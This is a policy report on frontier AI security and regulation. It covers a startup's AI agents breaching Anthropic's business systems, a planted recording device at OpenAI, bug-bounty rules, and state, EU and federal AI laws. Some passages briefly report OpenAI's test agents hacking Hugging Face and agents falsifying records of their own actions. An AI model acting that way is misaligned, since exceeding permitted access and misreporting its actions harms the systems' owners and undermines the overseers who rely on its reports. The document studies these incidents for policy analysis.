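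### Cathedral gets into Anthropic's business systems

Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the security startup Cathedral a few months before October. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then sent AI agents against the ordinary business programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and the agents found ways in within 12 hours, according to a Washington Post report retold by Inc. Russia.

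The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed frontier models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic account records. The agents did not access customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights.

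According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had closed the security holes, and found no sign that anyone else had used them.

The 12-hour figure leaves out the days the human researchers had already spent, but this hardly helps Anthropic, since a criminal can spend a few days too. It matters more that the attack succeeded against a supplier's software, while Anthropic's own software withstood it.

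RAND's scale requires a lab at SL1 to check that the software it uses has a good reputation, at SL2 to review its vendors' security, and at SL3 to have a supply chain about as secure as the lab itself. Few makers of sales or personnel software could meet the SL3 standard. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI startup Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He saw a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside vendors but described connections to third-party apps as an acute problem for the whole industry. Anthropic knew of the problem, and its own guide, *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, tells companies to hold their vendors to the standards they set for themselves.

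A senior administration official, speaking anonymously, said that if such a young company could get in, Chinese organisations would have little trouble. That is a fair inference about the business systems, but not about the weights. A lab that keeps its weights on separate machines does so because it expects occasional breaches of its office systems and wants to contain them. But the intrusion doesn't show that the separation would have held, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that Cathedral tried to go further. Both companies also had something to gain from their version of events, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to three federal agencies and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

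The Slack messages may matter more than the salaries. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same five-step approach to the know-how behind AI models, such as training methods and design tricks. This know-how is harder to protect than weights because it sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. It can also help a competitor that has its own chips build the next model, while stolen weights provide only one finished model. In September an Anthropic developer had resigned publicly, saying that the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging tools, according to РБК-Украина's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*.

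### The dispute over bug-bounty rules

Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws. Breaking into someone's computers is normally a crime, so such a programme has to come with a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Anthropic set these conditions in the version of May 2026:

- Exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists.
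- Don't read or use messages or other data, unless by accident.
- Keep no data, and report any that you reached.
- Tell no third party until Anthropic confirms in writing that you may.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted industry practice.

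Both claims could be true, because a researcher can touch very little data and still leave some activity out of the report. A company cleaning up after an intrusion needs a complete list of that activity to tell the researcher's traces apart from a real attacker's. On the other hand, a tester who stops at the first point of access can't say how much more is exposed, and in this case the finding was the range of what the agents reached. One message would have proved that Slack was open. The agents went some way beyond that by reaching salaries, transcripts and job offers, but outsiders can't judge whether they went too far without knowing how many records they opened.

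AI agents make the first condition harder to keep. A person can stop after one proof, but an agent told to look for ways in may open a great deal before anyone checks on it. The May rules have no clause on autonomous agents.

Anthropic's May rules also gave researchers little reason to look at suppliers. Its disclosure programme had once excluded systems run by third parties. The May rules dropped that exclusion, but they offer $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for a flaw that a third party fixes. Attacks that involve insiders or trick employees earn no reward, and the rules forbid researchers to deceive staff. That ban is sensible, since paying strangers to deceive staff would be unwise, but it means that a bounty programme can't test some of the most likely ways in. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise not to sue can't bind a supplier whose software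 the researcher broke into.

Jailbreaks fall under a separate, invitation-only programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and bars them from describing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The rule is reasonable because publishing a working jailbreak could do harm, but it also leaves the public dependent on Anthropic to learn how often its safeguards fail.

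### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September a specialist team searched an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment and found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. OpenAI used its own models to examine the device and concluded that an employee had planted it a few days earlier. The FBI arrested the employee on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He was a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer on the product team since July 2025.

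The criminal complaint, as described in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), alleges that office cameras recorded the employee near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one, which then recorded him checking behind the television. Staff also found a bag with his wallet and a second, similar device.

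He has pleaded not guilty. The 27 October indictment charges him only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. It does not include theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) pointed out.

Prosecutors have suggested more wrongdoing than they have charged. In mid-November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, stolen trade secrets or work for a foreign government. On 23 November they reported finding hundreds of audio files on the former OpenAI engineer's computer. Dozens were of meetings and conversations at OpenAI, and many of those discussed what "may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also cited a photograph of a confidential partnership document and his frequent contact with people affiliated with the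 Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His lawyer says that he has no special or covert ties to that government and that he gave investigators access to his phone.

The next day a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is set for 20 January, but the defence wants to postpone it, according to the Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

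Whatever the court decides about the engineer, the case shows that OpenAI's defences worked only in part. The search found the microphone, and routine sweeps for hidden devices are one of RAND's SL3 measures. But someone had managed to plant it in an executive meeting room, which had no camera to record who did it. Prosecutors describe recordings from throughout September, while OpenAI says someone planted the device only a few days before the end of the month. If both are right, somebody was recording meetings by another method for weeks before anyone noticed.

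OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Those categories don't include what people say in executive meetings, which is the kind of know-how that RAND's 2026 report covers.

One arrest can't show how common such insiders are, at OpenAI or elsewhere. RAND's experts had already agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and in 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi officials. Screening staff by nationality would be a poor response. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI from turning people away on that ground, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), and policy researchers warned that excluding foreign talent could badly slow American AI. Limits on who can enter a room or open a file apply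 to everyone, regardless of nationality.

OpenAI handled this incident much more openly than an earlier one. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputes his account of its security. In 2026 it referred the incident to the FBI before the arrest and confirmed it publicly within two weeks of finding the device, though a public criminal case would have made the incident hard to keep secret.

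### What strict security costs

The measures up to SL2 are mostly good practice for any company. Above that level they start to get in the way of research, since a researcher who needs two colleagues' approval to run an experiment runs fewer experiments. Experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab can't secure the weights without cutting the number to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial remedy, RAND suggests letting researchers work with the weights through software that answers their questions but prevents them from copying the file.

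SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. The security team must have the power to refuse requests from other parts of the company, and preventing leaks must come before other goals. Meeting SL4 would be a strong sign of security culture. Some SL5 measures involve rebuilding data centres and could take years.

If strict controls made every project take 10% longer, after a year a lab would be about five weeks behind a rival that started level and skipped them. Competition therefore discourages strict security, just as it discourages delaying a launch to fix a control. Labs don't publish the figures needed to show how large the delay is.

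Labs have their own reasons to prevent theft, but a theft can also harm others. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer. A lab that considers only its own interests will therefore probably protect its models less than the public would want, and the shortfall is likely to be largest against states, because defending against them costs the most.

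RAND thought that AI developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5, the top security level, and a proposal published by the think tank IFP calls for a national sprint to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first released in 2026, aims to turn that level into requirements for data centres that reduce productivity as little as possible. Disclosure laws such as California's make large developers describe how they secure their weights, but set no minimum level of security.

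A common minimum standard would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because every competitor would have to meet it. The signatories of the White House accord could negotiate one at their meetings on shared standards, though it would not bind developers that never signed.

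## Frontier AI laws in the states and the EU, and bills in Congress

The White House accord and the labs' security targets are voluntary, while laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union bind the same companies. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, but some bills now before Congress would.

### Three state laws with one definition of catastrophe

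All three state laws cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The laws also share a narrow definition of "catastrophic risk". A model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

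- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The cyber part of this definition leaves out the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, which was mainly that people would use the model to attack others. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would apparently not count, because a human would be supervising the model.

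The table compares the laws on the points where a developer's lawyers would start.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus audit results |
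| Cyber risk and model weights | The framework describes how the company handles catastrophic risks and secures unreleased weights | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on these risks | No provision in the Act | Protection for staff who work on these risks |
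| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state. Both states charge the developers for the cost of running the scheme.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. In practice, a company will follow the strictest version of each rule. From January, that means reporting a serious incident within 72 hours, even if California allows more time. Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS says in *Toward a Federal Framework* that a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks, and it lists similar bills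 in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Writing your own rules and keeping them

California's law requires a framework to cover ten topics, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law does not set its own thresholds, name a test that a model must pass, or set a minimum level of protection for weights.

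Under California's law, commitments that companies once made voluntarily become enforceable. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties if the developer breaks it. But the developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In this way, it could remove a commitment to pause like the one Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February.

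This gives companies a reason to promise little and to keep their commitments vague, because the attorney general can more easily check whether they have kept a precise one. The law also excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

The fines are small relative to developers' revenue. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and the largest developers earn far more. The penalty clauses in the California and New York laws cover only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but the laws specify no fine if it doesn't.

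New York's law closely resembles California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks they require identical. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* asks companies to describe their practices "in detail", which California's law does not. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and add reporting requirements. Over time, that office may matter more than the difference in wording, because California's law leaves the framework rules as the legislature wrote them.

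Protection for staff who report problems is one of the stronger provisions in California's law. A company may not punish a covered employee who reports a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and show the reports to directors every quarter. However, "covered" employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

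### What Illinois's audits add

Illinois passed its law in the summer of 2026 and was the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must have shown competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material departure from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and include the lead auditor's signature.

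The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports only to a committee of the company's board, and each company decides what "independent" means.

The audit's main value is that an auditor checks the company even when no one suspects a problem. In California, the attorney general would need a whistleblower, a leak or a public mistake to learn that a company was ignoring its framework. But an Illinois auditor will check the company against the framework the company wrote, so a company with a weak framework can pass an honest audit. The company also chooses and pays the auditor.

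The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that predates the final law, lets the auditor see unredacted material but allows the company to restrict note-taking and copying and to require review on its premises. Those precautions are sensible for information about how a company guards its weights, but they would slow down an audit of thousands of test records.

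### The first year of SB 53

The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported to California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and the state doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary before 1 January 2027.

The best-known incident of the year fell outside the law. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute makes four kinds of event reportable:

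- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

No one died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category comes closest to applying, since METR found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, but that category also requires a link to catastrophe.

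A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after linking the attack to its agents. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. The gap is in the definition, which New York and Illinois copied from California.

A developer must publish how it protects the weights of its frontier models, but the theft of those weights alone does not meet the definition of a reportable incident in any of the three states until somebody is hurt. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have five days to report such a theft.

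Enforcement has been just as limited. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the special safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute shows that companies can benefit under the law from writing vague frameworks, since OpenAI could use the vagueness of its own text in its defense. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. California sued OpenAI in November, but the claims described in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* were based on much older law on unfair competition and public nuisance.

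In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give a more generous account of the law's purpose. They argue that legislators face an evidence dilemma, because rules written too early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and is meant to let officials check it. Disclosure is working to some extent, but officials can barely check the evidence because the statute gives California no right to inspect a lab or test a model.

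### What California proposes next

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut a model down and clearer legal liability, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). After the summer's break-ins, Newsom asked experts to reconsider several of the same ideas. OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported.

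The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists them, and these matter most for security and testing:

- State officials could order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.
- Independent auditors would test models, and the state would license those auditors.
- The state might assign auditors to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own.
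- Companies would report more kinds of incident, within 48 hours.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- The government could limit the use of AI to design AI.

The governor's announcement, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), also calls for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards. That would change the law more than the shutdown power would, because auditors could then check a company against the state's standards and not just the company's own document.

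Rif Saurous of METR, an AI evaluator, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Having the state assign auditors would ease this pressure, because they would have less to lose from giving a lab a bad report.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will be responsible for seeing them through. Two bills that Newsom signed in September will provide some of the necessary infrastructure. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027.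 Illinois's audit requirement starts a month later, so its first auditors may have little official guidance to follow.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reaches further down the range of models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this class have had to do four things:

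- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the equipment that holds it adequately against attack.

Models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. These duties are broad, but they require companies to test and protect their models, whereas the American state laws mostly require companies to describe how they do so.

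The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes hacking one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

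Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed out of the White House accord, signed the Code, as did the French developer Mistral. Meta, whose chief executive proposed the accord, refused to sign the Code in 2025. The Act still applies to Meta, which must find another way to show that it complies.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million, far more than California's maximum for one violation.

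The Act still has no approval step. A developer decides for itself that its model is ready to release, and the Commission can intervene afterwards. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, it relies on the company's own assessment, and the regulator can ask to see the evidence.

Another limit is that the Commission can remove a model from the European market but has no evident way to obtain one that the US government doesn't want shared abroad. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it was sharing the model only with selected partners. The Commission had no enforcement powers yet, so European officials had to ask for access. On 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement on access, though its terms were not fully clear. According to PPC Land (2026), people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission, and that Washington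 opposed sharing the model broadly with other governments. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners altogether from two newer Anthropic models.

### Who could stop a release under the federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to go beyond the voluntary testing in the June 2026 executive order. The table covers three bills and three drafts.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a release |
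|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | The government, which must approve an advanced model first |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The government |
| American AI Security Act, from Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, whose recommendations the developer must generally carry out |
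| Draft by senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Still in dispute | The government, though a company could go to federal court |
| Draft circulated by Anthropic | Evaluators, who would need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |

The details of the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The details of Anthropic's draft come from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The Senate negotiators had not published any text when Stan (2026) described their plan in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

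The main difference between the proposals is whether a developer needs government approval before selling a model. Schiff's bill requires it, while Anthropic's draft allows the sale unless the government persuades a judge to block it. Blocking a model before release would be hard, because proving that a catastrophe is imminent usually takes evidence that only comes from using the model.

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give the NSA 30 days to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the agency could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk. Substantially modified models would go through the same review. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

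The proposals also differ on whether they would override state AI laws. The first three in the table would leave stronger state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. Anthropic's proposal would override some, but after Politico published it, the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

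Overriding state laws would make compliance simpler for developers, who could then follow one incident form and one deadline. That benefit would not be worth it if the federal rule were weaker. Trahan's bill, for instance, sets no binding federal safety standards, while California may soon have binding standards of its own.

Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A version with Republican co-sponsors, such as Gottheimer and Lawler's, has a better chance than the others, and the review deadline probably helps.

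### The case for approval before release

When a developer releases a model, much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to use it. They can't refuse the product, and they can't sue under the New York and Illinois laws, which expressly create no private right to do so. Fines are small and come after the harm. A review before release is one of the few ways to protect these people before they are harmed.

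Requiring rival developers to pass the same review also reduces the pressure on them to release quickly, because each loses less by delaying a launch to fix a safeguard.

Companies could also benefit from a statute. One with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal would have protected Anthropic better in June than the voluntary system did.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so a check before release may be the only one.

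### The case against it

Reviewers are scarce both inside and outside the government. Gottheimer himself says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly two a month since its first agreements with developers in 2024. If five developers each released a new or substantially changed model every two months, the country would need 30 reviews a year. At 60 days each, about five would be running at any time, and each would have to support a decision that could survive a lawsuit.

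Regulators, evaluators and labs are hiring from the same small group of people, and money alone won't expand it quickly. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report on SB 53, one author has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser went to OpenAI. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, says that defining the models that need review too broadly would exhaust the few people able to do it, while defining them too narrowly would let dangerous models through.

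Delaying a model's release hurts defenders as well as the developer. A 60-day review would last about two-fifths of the time it takes models' hacking ability to double, by AISI's February estimate. Defenders would wait for the better model along with everyone else, while attackers could use the newest open model. The harm is smaller if selected defenders get access during the review, as they did with Mythos Preview.

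The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that regulation should start with mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker objection to a review whose methods the reviewer can update. The first year of SB 53 also suggests that transparency alone produces little that outsiders can check.

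Approval can also mislead, because a model that cannot complete a hacking test may still be dangerous. An approved model might therefore get less scrutiny than it deserves, and its developer would cite the approval if sued.

Events in the summer of 2026 best support the objection that release is the wrong time to examine a model. A rule that required review only before release would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators inside companies might have reached it, and so might California's proposal for independent testing throughout training and development. Both are more intrusive than a pre-release review and would need even more of the people who are in short supply.

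U.S. approval rules also do not apply abroad. If the federal government held back an American open model, users could download a Chinese one that no American agency had reviewed. A separate bill from Gottheimer would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but everyone else could still use them.

Finally, a government that can refuse a release can use that power against a company it dislikes. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which the judge called retaliation for protected speech. Court review, written reasons and a deadline would limit such abuse, though a company with a launch waiting may settle before a judge can rule, as Anthropic did in June.

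Of the published designs, a short review that ends automatically at a deadline best addresses these objections. It suits the narrow class of models with serious hacking or weapons ability, and matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights. Its weakness is that an understaffed reviewer would miss deadlines, and any model it had not tested would be released by default.
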